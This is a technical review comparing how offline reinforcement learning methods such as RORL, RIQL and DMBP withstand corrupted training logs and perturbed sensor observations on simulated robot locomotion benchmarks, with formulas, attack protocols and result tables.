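# Corrupted training data and perturbed observations in offline reinforcement learning: does robustness to one carry over to the other?

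## What is attacked in each case, and when?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to act using a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no further interaction with the environment. It is used where trial and error is too expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and health care. Errors can enter the dataset when it is collected, and sensors can give the program wrong readings after training. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) separates the two problems as training-time and testing-time robustness. Each has its own attacks, defences and measurement practices, and the measurement practices differ enough that they must be compared before asking whether a defence against one problem helps with the other.

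### Learning to walk from a log

Walker2d, a standard test in this field, is a simulated two-legged robot. At each time step the controller receives the robot's state $s$, which consists of 17 numbers for the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles and the velocities. It outputs an action $a$, a torque for each of six joints. The simulator then returns a reward $r$, which is higher for faster forward movement, and the next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions. The aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ (typically 0.99) per step. Papers usually report a normalised score, on which a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100.

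In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains only on a log of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, without acting in the environment. Most of the work discussed here takes its logs from D4RL, a public benchmark collection. Its "medium-replay" log for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, records another agent's experience while that agent was still learning. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this log contains 302,000 transitions from 1,093 attempts at walking.

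Many methods learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Training pulls this estimate towards a value target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The target contains the Q-function's own estimate for the next state. An error there passes to the states that lead up to it.

It also contains an action $a'$ that the log may never have recorded. Perhaps the walker never kicked back hard from a half-crouch. The Q-function still returns a value for that kick. If the value is too high, the policy comes to favour the kick, and because training uses only the log, the walker never tries it and falls, which would correct the error. This mismatch between the logged behaviour and the learned policy is called distribution shift, and Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) name it in *RORL* as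 the main challenge of offline learning. The common remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the value estimates wherever the data give little support. One way is to train several Q-functions in parallel (a Q-ensemble) and either use the lowest estimate or subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the estimates. Other methods keep the policy close to the logged actions instead.

### Two places to interfere

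Data corruption affects the log. A joint sensor drifted, a script mislabelled the rewards, or somebody edited the file, and by the time training starts some share $c$ of the transitions contains wrong numbers. That share is the corruption rate. The corruption scale $\eta$ is the largest change to a corrupted element, in standard deviations of the dimension concerned. (The papers write $\varepsilon$ both for this scale and for the deployment radius below, which invites confusion.)

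Observation perturbation leaves the log alone. The trained policy is already running, and something changes the reading between the robot's sensors and the policy:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s), \qquad \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The policy acts on the false reading $\hat s$, but the physics $P$ determines the robot's next state from its true state $s$. The middle condition limits the change in each dimension of the reading to at most the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Zhang and colleagues first defined this problem formally in 2020, as the state-adversarial Markov decision process.

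| | Data corruption | Observation perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Logged states, actions, rewards or next states | The observation on its way to the policy |
| Time | Once, before training | During deployment |
| Frequency | A share $c$ of transitions, usually 30% | Every step |
| Bound | $\eta$ standard deviations per dimension, usually 1; rewards follow a separate rule | $\varepsilon$ per dimension of the normalised observation, at most 0.15 to 0.5 depending on the test |
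| Attacker's knowledge | For random noise, the spread of the data; for most adversarial versions, a Q-function and policy pretrained on clean data | For random noise, nothing about the policy; for adversarial versions, a policy and sometimes a Q-function |
| Defender's information | The whole log, with no marks on the bad entries and no way to query the environment | The perturbed observations so far, without the true states |

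We infer that the deployment attacks perturb the observation at every step, because the papers define these attacks for any state and don't specify an attack rate.

Only states are attacked both in the training data and at deployment. Reward corruption has no deployment counterpart because, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* explains, the reward function does not directly affect how a finished policy performs. Corruption of logged actions has no deployment counterpart either. Disturbing the torques that a deployed robot executes is a third problem, which *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) studies. So there is an obvious way for robustness to carry over when the corruption affects states, and a much less obvious one when it affects rewards.

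The errors also spread in different directions, backward through the log during training and forward in time at deployment. Suppose the log records the walker's next state as close to a fall when the robot was upright. The value target for that step drops, then the targets for the steps before it. Corruption experiments commonly run 3 million updates of 256 transitions each, so training on a log of 302,000 transitions uses the false entry about 2,500 times, which gives a network ample opportunity to memorise the error. At deployment, a misread tilt produces a wrong torque, which causes a real stumble, and the next perturbation falls on a robot that is already off balance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding along the trajectory as a difference from attacks on ordinary supervised learning.

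### How researchers corrupt a log

The standard protocol comes from Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, the paper that introduced RIQL, a method for learning from corrupted data. (Rui Yang is first author of this paper and of RORL, and joint first author of the paper by Xu and colleagues, so the shared conventions are no accident.) For the random attack on states they draw 30% of the transitions and add noise to each dimension separately:

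$$\hat s = s + \lambda \odot \mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\eta, \eta]^{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of each dimension over the whole dataset and $\eta = 1$. On the Walker2d log that comes to about 90,600 altered states. Actions and next states get the same treatment.

The reward attack replaces the original value with one drawn uniformly between $-30\eta$ and $30\eta$. The factor of 30 makes the changes large, because offline methods tend to be robust to small random changes to rewards.

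The adversarial versions optimise the corruptions instead of drawing them at random. Yang and colleagues first train an agent on the clean log with EDAC, a pessimistic ensemble method, and keep its Q-function $Q_p$ and policy $\pi_p$. To attack a state, they keep the recorded action $a$ and use 100 steps of gradient descent to find a replacement state $\hat s$ that minimises $Q_p(\hat s, a)$ within the same bound of $\eta$ standard deviations. For an action attack they search over $\hat a$ instead, and for a next state they minimise $Q_p(\hat s', \pi_p(\hat s'))$. The attacker needs clean data and a pretrained agent but does not need to know which algorithm the defender will run.

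The adversarial reward attack multiplies the reward by $-\eta$, without any search. At $\eta = 1$, this just flips the reward's sign. Adversarial corruption is therefore not reliably worse than random corruption. On Walker2d, EDAC scored 4.3 with random reward corruption and 57.3 with adversarial reward corruption, though the second score varied a lot between training runs.

A corruption rate of 30% can also do different amounts of damage depending on how the data are stored. Yang and colleagues store transitions as separate records, so a state can be wrong in one record and right in the previous one, where it appears as the next state. Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, because their method (the Robust Decision Transformer, or RDT) predicts actions from sequences. In a trajectory, each next state is also the state of the following step, so one false state corrupts two transitions.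 With 30% of states altered at random, about 51% of transitions ($1 - 0.7^2$) contain at least one false state. Both papers also run a mixed attack, which selects the entries to corrupt separately for each kind of element. In trajectory storage, corrupting 30% each of states, actions and rewards leaves at least one error in about 76% of transitions ($1 - 0.7^4$).

Later work has continued to use this protocol. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) holds the rate at 0.3 while varying the scale, and the scale at 1.0 while varying the rate. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) uses the same noise and extends the attacks to a later phase of online training. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses a similar name for a different procedure, which changes the data-collection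 rule so that uniformly random actions replace 20%, 30% or 40% of the original actions. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those from the other two papers.

### How researchers attack a deployed policy

Yang and colleagues, who built RORL to withstand perturbed observations by smoothing the policy and its Q-functions, use three attacks. The random attack draws $\hat s$ uniformly from the box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true state. The other two look for a damaging point in that box:

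$$\text{action difference:}\quad \max_{\hat s} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \text{min-Q:}\quad \min_{\hat s} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big).$$

$D_J$ is Jeffrey's divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. The action-difference attack needs access to the policy and finds the reading that most changes the robot's action, whether or not the change hurts performance. The min-Q attack also needs the Q-function, and finds the reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

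Min-Q resembles the adversarial corruption of logged states, but when an attacker edits a log, the false state $\hat s$ is a direct input to the Q-function. In Min-Q, which acts at deployment, the Q-function takes the true state $s$, because that is where the robot is, and $\hat s$ affects the Q-value only through the action the policy chooses in response.

An attack's strength depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches for a harmful observation. In their weaker attack, Yang and colleagues sample 50 candidate observations and keep the worst. In the stronger one, they start from 20 random points and take 10 gradient steps from each, which lowers scores further. They also found that uniform noise has little effect on offline methods built on ensembles, so passing only a random-noise test is weak evidence that a policy is robust.

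Xu and colleagues use the random attack and a variant of the action difference attack. In the variant, they choose whichever of 50 candidate perturbations has the worst effect on a separate policy, pretrained with implicit Q-learning (IQL, the method on which RIQL builds). Every method therefore faces an attack designed against the same IQL policy. This makes it easier to compare a transformer with an ensemble, but the attack is probably weaker against policies that don't resemble the IQL policy, and it does not measure the worst case for any method.

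### One standard deviation against 0.15

Normalising an observation usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the corruption scale $\eta$ and the attack radius $\varepsilon$ are in roughly the same unit. Computing the standard deviation from an already corrupted log makes little difference, since noise at $c = 0.3$ and $\eta = 1$ inflates it by about 5%. In the motivating test of the RORL paper, Yang and colleagues attack a Walker2d policy with radii from 0 to 0.15. Their main experiments go up to 0.3, and Xu and colleagues go up to 0.5. The standard corruption scale is 1.0, nearly seven times the largest radius in the motivating test.

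The total amount of noise is fairly similar in the two cases. Random corruption adds a uniform draw between $-1$ and $1$, with an average size of 0.5, to only 30% of the states, so it moves each dimension by 0.15 standard deviations on average over the whole log. But the log has large errors in some entries and none in the rest, whereas the deployed policy gets a small error in every observation.

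Practically every corrupted state in the standard protocol lies outside the region that the deployment tests explore, which matters a great deal for a defence that protects a small neighbourhood around each state. A corrupted Walker2d state lands within 0.15 of the true one only if all 17 noise draws are that small, and the chance of this is $0.15^{17}$, or about 1 in $10^{14}$. Even at a radius of 0.5, the expected number of such states among the 90,600 is below one.

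Data corruption is not necessarily the harder problem. In the single-element attack on separate records, 70% of the logged states are still correct, and a learner can in principle use them to limit the influence of the corrupted ones. A deployed policy has no such majority of correct states to rely on, and a well-aimed change of 0.1 at every step may do more harm than an occasional large random one.

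### Four test conditions

With two stages that can each be clean or attacked, there are four ways to test a method.

| | Clean deployment | Perturbed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | The ordinary benchmark | The usual test for perturbation defences such as RORL |
| Corrupted training | The usual test for corruption defences such as RIQL | The combined test of Xu and colleagues |

Papers on corrupted training data normally test agents in a clean environment. Yang and colleagues train RIQL and the methods compared with it on corrupted logs, then run each trained agent for 10 episodes of at most 1,000 steps with accurate observations, and average the results over four training runs. Papers on perturbed observations normally train on clean data. The RORL experiments use unmodified D4RL logs and perturb observations only at evaluation. The attack tests for RORL use "medium" data,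 which a single moderately competent policy generated, while the main RIQL results use medium-replay data. Comparing a RORL score from one paper with a RIQL score from the other would therefore mix up the effects of method, attack and dataset.

A direct test of carry-over puts each method in the other's usual condition, with RORL trained on corrupted data and deployed on clean observations, and RIQL or RDT trained on clean data and deployed on perturbed observations. The combined test, with corrupted training data and perturbed observations, is harder to interpret because a low score could come from the corrupted data alone. Xu and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this problem by using perturbation radii of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The runs at radius 0 show the damage from corrupted training data alone, and comparing them with the runs at larger radii shows the further loss from perturbed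 observations.

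## How does smoothing protect a policy from perturbed observations?

Smoothing trains a policy to respond to similar readings in nearly the same way, so a small sensor error can change the torques only slightly. The idea comes from online reinforcement learning, where the learner can practise in the environment. Smoothing alone works much less well on a fixed log, and RORL combines it with pessimism about the perturbed states.

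### How much return an attacker can take

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process as a tuple $(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. It adds $B$ to the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. When the true state is $s$, an adversary $\nu$ picks a false reading $\hat s$ from the permitted set $B(s)$ and shows it to the policy instead. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, most research in this line takes $B(s)$ to be the box of radius $\varepsilon$ around $s$.

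For a given policy $\pi$, the optimal adversary $\nu^*$ minimizes the expected return from every state. The natural goal is a policy that does best against its own optimal adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) restates the 2020 paper's finding that an optimal stationary policy, one that uses only the current observation, need not exist. Several true states can produce the same false observation, and earlier observations help to tell them apart.

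The 2020 paper therefore bounds the damage to a given policy. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the policy's expected return from $s$ with accurate observations, and $V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s)$ for its return under the optimal adversary. Then

$$\max_s \left[V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\right] \;\le\; C \,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad C = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}.$$

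$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in a single step. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If no permitted perturbation of the observations changes the policy's action distribution, the attacker cannot reduce the policy's expected return.

With that definition of total variation, the published constant is slightly too small. Suppose a robot earns $+1$ per step while upright and $-1$ per step from the step where it falls onward. It never falls when its policy receives true readings, but falls with probability 0.01 per step when the readings are false. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the attack lowers the return by 0.079, but the formula's upper bound on the loss is 0.06. Replacing the leading 1 in the bracket with $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes the constant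 $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which raises the bound to 0.08. At the usual $\gamma = 0.99$, the two versions differ by only 1%.

Either way, at $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is about $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while two returns can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, the perturbed observation must shift the mean action by no more than a fortieth of the policy's standard deviation. The theorem gives a reason to reduce the change in the action distribution, but it does not certify trained policies.

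### From the bound to a training penalty

Total variation is awkward to optimise directly. Pinsker's inequality replaces it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that has a simple formula for Gaussians:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the squared distance between their mean actions divided by $2\sigma^2$. Training can therefore search the box around each state for the observation that changes the mean action most, and adjust the policy to reduce that change. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on this change to two standard online algorithms, PPO and DDPG. The penalty averages over the states in the training batch, but the theorem requires the maximum over all states, so the average can be low even if, in a few states,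 a small error changes the action completely.

SR²L, an online method that Shen and colleagues published in 2020, smooths the Q-function as well as the policy. Its two penalties are

$$\mathcal R^\pi = \mathbb E_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \mathcal R^Q = \mathbb E_{s,a} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(Q(s,a) - Q(\hat s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, and the states and actions come from the current policy's own experience. RORL takes over both penalties with changes.

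### The extra difficulty of a fixed log

An offline learner cannot visit a state to correct an overestimate of its value. It also cannot train under attack, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* does online by alternately training an adversary and the policy against each other. It can add noise to a logged state to generate a perturbed state $\hat s$, but the log doesn't record what happens there.

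Smoothing can even make this worse. Suppose the log contains a state in which a walker leans forward at speed, and the state has a high value because the stride succeeded. If the walker leaned slightly further, it would fall, but the log has no example of this. A smoothing loss pulls the value of the greater lean up towards that of the successful stride. Yang and colleagues identify this overestimation at the edge of the data as the reason offline learning can't simply adopt the online penalties.

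They first showed that conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, has the problem that smoothing addresses. They trained CQL on the walker2d-medium log, with and without their smoothing loss, and attacked logged states with radii of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14. As the radius grew, plain CQL's Q-values moved further from their unperturbed curve, while the smoothed version's were steadier. They then ran both policies under the action-difference attack at 100 radii between 0 and 0.15. Plain CQL lost much of its performance even under tiny perturbations, and smoothing helped considerably, most of all at the larger radii. The result also held under the stronger min-Q attack.

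The performance curves are better evidence than the Q-value plots, which show $Q(\hat s, a)$, the value of the logged action at the perturbed observation $\hat s$. Because the robot's true state is still $s$, a jagged Q-function harms performance at deployment only indirectly, through the policy that learned from it during training.

### RORL term by term

RORL trains $K = 10$ Q-functions and one policy. The base algorithm is SAC-10, which is soft actor-critic, a standard method, with ten Q-functions instead of its usual two. For a logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, every Q-function trains towards the same value target:

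$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\min_{j=1,\dots,K} Q'_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right].$$

$Q'_j$ is a slowly updated copy of the $j$-th Q-function, which keeps the target from changing too quickly. The term with $\alpha$ rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Taking the minimum makes the target pessimistic. For ten independent, normally distributed estimates, the minimum would lie about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so it falls furthest below the mean where the estimates disagree most.

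The Q-smoothing loss compares a logged state with a perturbed one, holding the logged action fixed. With $\delta = Q_i(\hat s, a) - Q_i(s,a)$,

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{smooth}} = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left[(1-\tau)\max(\delta,0)^2 + \tau \min(\delta,0)^2\right], \qquad \tau = 0.2.$$

If the perturbed state's value is 10 points above the logged state's, the loss is $0.8 \times 100 = 80$. If it is 10 points below, the loss is 20. SR²L would penalize both equally, but in offline learning an inflated value is riskier than a low one. Too much asymmetry causes problems, however. In tests on clean observations, $\tau = 0$ gave poor results, and Yang and colleagues note that a very small $\tau$ can inflate the values of logged state-action pairs. Presumably, this is because raising $Q(s,a)$ also narrows the gap. Equal weights, at $\tau = 0.5$, did worse than no Q-smoothing.

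Unequal weights don't solve the problem of the greater lean, since the loss still pulls its value upward, only less strongly. RORL therefore adds an uncertainty penalty on perturbed states paired with the actions that the current policy would choose there:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ood}} = \mathbb E_{\hat s \in B(s),\, \hat a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)}\left[\big(\bar Q_i(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda u(\hat s,\hat a) - Q_i(\hat s,\hat a)\big)^2\right].$$

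Here $u$ is the standard deviation of the ten Q-values, and $\bar Q_i$ equals $Q_i$ but counts as a constant in gradient computation. The target lies $\lambda u$ below the current estimate, so each step pushes the estimate down in proportion to the disagreement among the Q-values. Near well-covered data the push is small and the ordinary value target corrects it, but nothing corrects it in sparse regions, so the value falls there. Too strong a push would make all the values negative, so $\lambda$ decays from 1 to 0.1 in the attack experiments on walker2d-medium. PBRL, an earlier ensemble method, uses a similar penalty but applies it only to logged states.

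Each Q-function minimises the sum

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')}\left[\big(y - Q_i(s,a)\big)^2 + \beta_Q \mathcal L_{\mathrm{smooth}} + \beta_{\mathrm{ood}} \mathcal L_{\mathrm{ood}}\right],$$

and the policy minimises

$$\mathbb E_{s,\, a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[-\min_j Q_j(s,a) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta_P \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\right].$$

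Training thus favors actions that have high values under even the most pessimistic Q-function. The last term, the penalty that the theorem motivates, limits how much the policy's action distribution changes as the observation varies within the box. Jeffrey's divergence $D_J$ averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, so Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_J/2}$.

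RORL approximates each maximum by drawing 10 or 20 random points in the box and keeping the worst. So few points cover a 17-dimensional box only sparsely. Yang and colleagues also tried gradient steps during training, which searched for perturbations more carefully but produced policies of about the same quality.

### Training radii

Each of the three added terms has its own radius. Yang and colleagues used one set of radii for the ordinary benchmark and larger ones for the attack experiments:

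| Dataset | Policy smoothing, clean / attack | Q-smoothing, clean / attack | Uncertainty penalty, clean / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 0.001 / 0.05 | 0.001 / 0.03 | not used |
| walker2d-medium | 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 |
| hopper-medium | 0.005 / 0.01 | 0.005 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

HalfCheetah and Hopper are a two-legged runner and a one-legged jumper from the same simulator as Walker2d. The attacks go up to a radius of 0.3, which is more than four times the largest training radius and, on hopper-medium, thirty times the radius of the policy smoothing, so any robustness at the upper end is extrapolation.

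### Scores with accurate observations

On the ordinary benchmark, RORL averaged 85.7 over fifteen logs, five for each of the three robots. EDAC's published average was 82.9, using 10 to 50 Q-functions depending on the task. When Yang and colleagues limited EDAC to ten Q-functions, the number RORL uses, it averaged 71.2. PBRL averaged 74.4, CQL 70.2, SAC-10 50.8 and plain imitation of the logged actions 49.7. On walker2d-medium, RORL scored 102.4, compared with a published 92.5 for EDAC and 79.5 for CQL.

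A little smoothing, together with the uncertainty penalty, can help even without an attack, though not on every dataset. On walker2d-medium-replay, RORL scored 90.4, compared with 94.0 for the ten-network EDAC. On tasks with a simulated robotic hand, RORL ranked among the top two methods on 6 of 12 logs, but on one pen-handling log it scored 35.7, compared with 74.9 for PBRL.

These clean scores come from agents trained with the small radii. Training with the larger radii seems to lower the clean score. On walker2d-medium, the more strongly smoothed agent averaged 94.1 under random noise, whether the average weighted all radii equally or favoured the larger ones. This suggests that its score barely changes as the noise grows and that its clean score is around 94, about 8 points below the benchmark result.

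### Scores under attack

Yang and colleagues trained on the three medium logs for the attack experiments and summarised each curve by a robust score, the mean normalised score over attack radii from 0 to 0.3. The "strong" attacks below add gradient steps to random sampling. EDAC and SAC-10 each have ten Q-functions.

| Dataset and method | Random | Action difference | Strong action difference | Min-Q | Strong min-Q | Mean |
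|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium, RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| walker2d-medium, EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| walker2d-medium, SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| hopper-medium, RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| hopper-medium, EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| hopper-medium, SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
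| halfcheetah-medium, RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium, EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium, SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 41.1 |

RORL scores highest under every adversarial attack. Its mean advantage over EDAC is more than 10 points on Walker2d and Hopper but under 4 on HalfCheetah. Under random noise, EDAC is slightly ahead on two of the three robots, so the paper's claim that RORL wins consistently on this measure is a little too strong. SAC-10 scored 0.8 on Hopper even with accurate observations, so the attacks don't explain its low scores there.

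RORL's score on Walker2d drops from 91.0 to 56.9 when the action-difference attacker adds gradient steps. The weaker attacker uses only random sampling, which is almost exactly how RORL generates its own training perturbations, so RORL should do well against it. But RORL still leads EDAC by close to 20 points under the stronger attack, so training on similar perturbations doesn't explain its whole advantage.

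If anything, the min-Q comparison understates RORL's advantage. The attacker uses the victim's own Q-function, and a smooth Q-function makes harmful observations easier to find than a jagged one does. Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the Q-functions, using RORL's to attack EDAC and EDAC's to attack RORL. With the swap, RORL's lead at the largest perturbation radius on Walker2d grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points.

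### How much of this is smoothing?

Yang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time on walker2d-medium. The percentages are each version's scores under the weaker forms of the two adversarial attacks, relative to its score under random noise. Random noise does little harm on this task, so the score under random noise roughly approximates clean performance.

| Version | Random | Action difference | Min-Q | Mean, all five attacks |
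|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 (97%) | 71.0 (75%) | 71.2 |
| No Q-smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 (98%) | 62.2 (67%) | 68.7 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 (85%) | 67.1 (72%) | 65.3 |
| Penalty at logged states only | 74.1 | 70.5 (95%) | 46.3 (62%) | 52.4 |
| No uncertainty penalty | 68.4 | 62.0 (91%) | 35.9 (52%) | 45.2 |

Yang and colleagues rank the terms by mean score, which puts the uncertainty penalty first by a wide margin. But much of that margin arises because removing the penalty makes the agent worse at the task itself. Without the penalty, the agent scores only 68.4 even under random noise, and SAC-10, the underlying algorithm, is unreliable on this log (it averages 46.7 with accurate observations, with a standard deviation of 45.3 between training runs).

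Policy smoothing matters most against an attacker who tries to change the agent's action. Without it, the agent scores 15% lower under this attack than under random noise, instead of 3% lower. The uncertainty penalty helps more than smoothing against an attacker who looks for low-value actions. Responding steadily to false observations is of limited use if the policy has learned to take actions whose value was overestimated.

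HalfCheetah offers a cleaner test of smoothing alone. RORL omits the uncertainty penalty there because ten Q-functions already provide enough pessimism, so it differs from SAC-10 only in the two smoothing losses. These losses raise the mean score under attack from 41.1 to 43.6. They improve scores under all four adversarial attacks but lower the score under random noise by 1.5 points.

Adding smoothing to other offline methods also helped little or lowered performance. It made IQL slightly more robust on Walker2d and Hopper but had little effect on HalfCheetah. With EDAC on walker2d-medium, it helped a little at radii of 0.2 to 0.3 but lowered performance over the range as a whole. S4RL, which trains the Q-functions on perturbed copies of the logged states without lowering their values, gave PBRL a slight gain on Walker2d and almost none on HalfCheetah. CQL's large improvement is therefore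 not typical. Smoothing reliably protects an offline policy only when combined with a way to keep the values of perturbed states low, which may need tuning for each robot.

### What it costs

RORL took 29.6 seconds per 1,000 training steps on the hopper-medium dataset, using one V100 graphics card. SAC-10 took 12.7 seconds, EDAC 17.9, CQL 32.4 and PBRL 103. Over the full 3 million steps, that comes to about 25 hours for RORL and 15 for EDAC. RORL used 2.1 GB of memory, compared with 1.8 GB for EDAC.

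Most of the extra training time is spent searching for perturbations. The version with gradient steps took 72.7 seconds per 1,000 training steps, even though it used gradient steps only half the time. Q-smoothing is the slowest of the three added terms and contributes least to robustness, so Yang and colleagues suggest dropping it when computing time is short. Using more Q-functions does improve robustness. Agents with six, eight and ten performed similarly without an attack, but the one with ten held up best as the attack radius grew. These additions are used only in training, so the deployed policy is an ordinary network that takes no extra computation to run.

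### Repairing the reading instead

A smoothed policy responds only to the current reading, although earlier readings and actions also carry information about where the robot really is. In *DMBP* (2024), Zhihe Yang and Yunjian Xu leave the policy unchanged and add a denoiser that uses this history to clean each reading before the policy receives it. They argue that training against worst-case perturbations can make policies too cautious, and that RORL's protection may fade quickly as the noise grows, especially for robots with many joints.

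The denoiser is a diffusion model trained to predict the Gaussian noise added to logged states. At deployment, it treats each observation as a partly noised state and removes the noise over several steps, using the previous action and its own earlier estimates of the state. It does this 50 times in parallel and passes the average of the results to the policy.

Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up, and a denoiser trained only on true histories would never have seen inputs containing its own errors. Yang and Xu therefore train it on short stretches of trajectory in which its own estimates gradually replace the true past states, and they penalise the prediction error at every step. They report that DMBP makes existing offline methods considerably more robust to random noise and to both kinds of adversarial attack. It can also fill in dimensions that a broken sensor no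 longer reports, which smoothing was not designed to do. Their perturbation radii refer to unnormalised states, unlike RORL's, so equal radii in the two papers don't mean equally strong attacks.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) extends this approach to readings with an offset that changes over time, such as those from a sensor that slowly drifts. It combines forecasts of the offset with candidate states from a diffusion model. For comparison, it also builds a version of DMBP that uses the forecasts to correct the offset before denoising. That experiment exposed two practical weaknesses in DMBP. The user must set the number of denoising steps by hand for each scale and type of noise, and the method relies on knowing the true state at the start of an episode. The reported scores favor DMBP because they come from the best setting found at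 test time, which a robot's operator could not know in advance.

The work on drift addresses a different problem from RORL's bounded adversary, so it doesn't supersede RORL's results. Newer work on that adversary, such as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trains online. *ADG* (2025), which presents a method for cleaning corrupted logs, points out that DMBP assumes clean training data. DMBP's denoiser learns from the log what a true state looks like, so if the log contains false states, it learns those as well.

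## How do learning methods cope with corrupted data?

A learning method can cope with corrupted data by copying the logged actions instead of using a Q-function to find better ones, limiting how much any single entry affects the result, or overwriting entries that look wrong. IQL copies actions, and RIQL adds limits on the effect of outliers. The Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) uses no Q-function, limits the effect of outliers, and overwrites entries that look wrong.

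### Copying the better actions

EDAC and RORL train the policy to choose whichever action has the highest pessimistic Q-value. If false data have left a spurious peak in the Q-function, the policy climbs it. IQL evaluates only actions that appear in the log. Alongside the Q-function it trains a second function, $V(s)$, which estimates the value of a state without reference to a particular action:

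$$\mathcal L_Q = \mathbb E\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal L_V = \mathbb E\left[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\right].$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, an error counts 0.7 when the logged action is better than $V(s)$ and 0.3 when it is worse. $V(s)$ therefore settles above the average value of the logged actions, nearer to that of the good ones. This weighting is called expectile regression. The policy then imitates the log, with more weight on actions that beat $V(s)$:

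$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{(s,a)}\left[\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)\log \pi(a \mid s)\right], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

At $\beta = 3$, an action with an advantage $A$ of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with an advantage of $-0.5$ gets 0.22. A false value changes how strongly the policy copies a logged action, but it does not push the policy toward actions far from those in the log.

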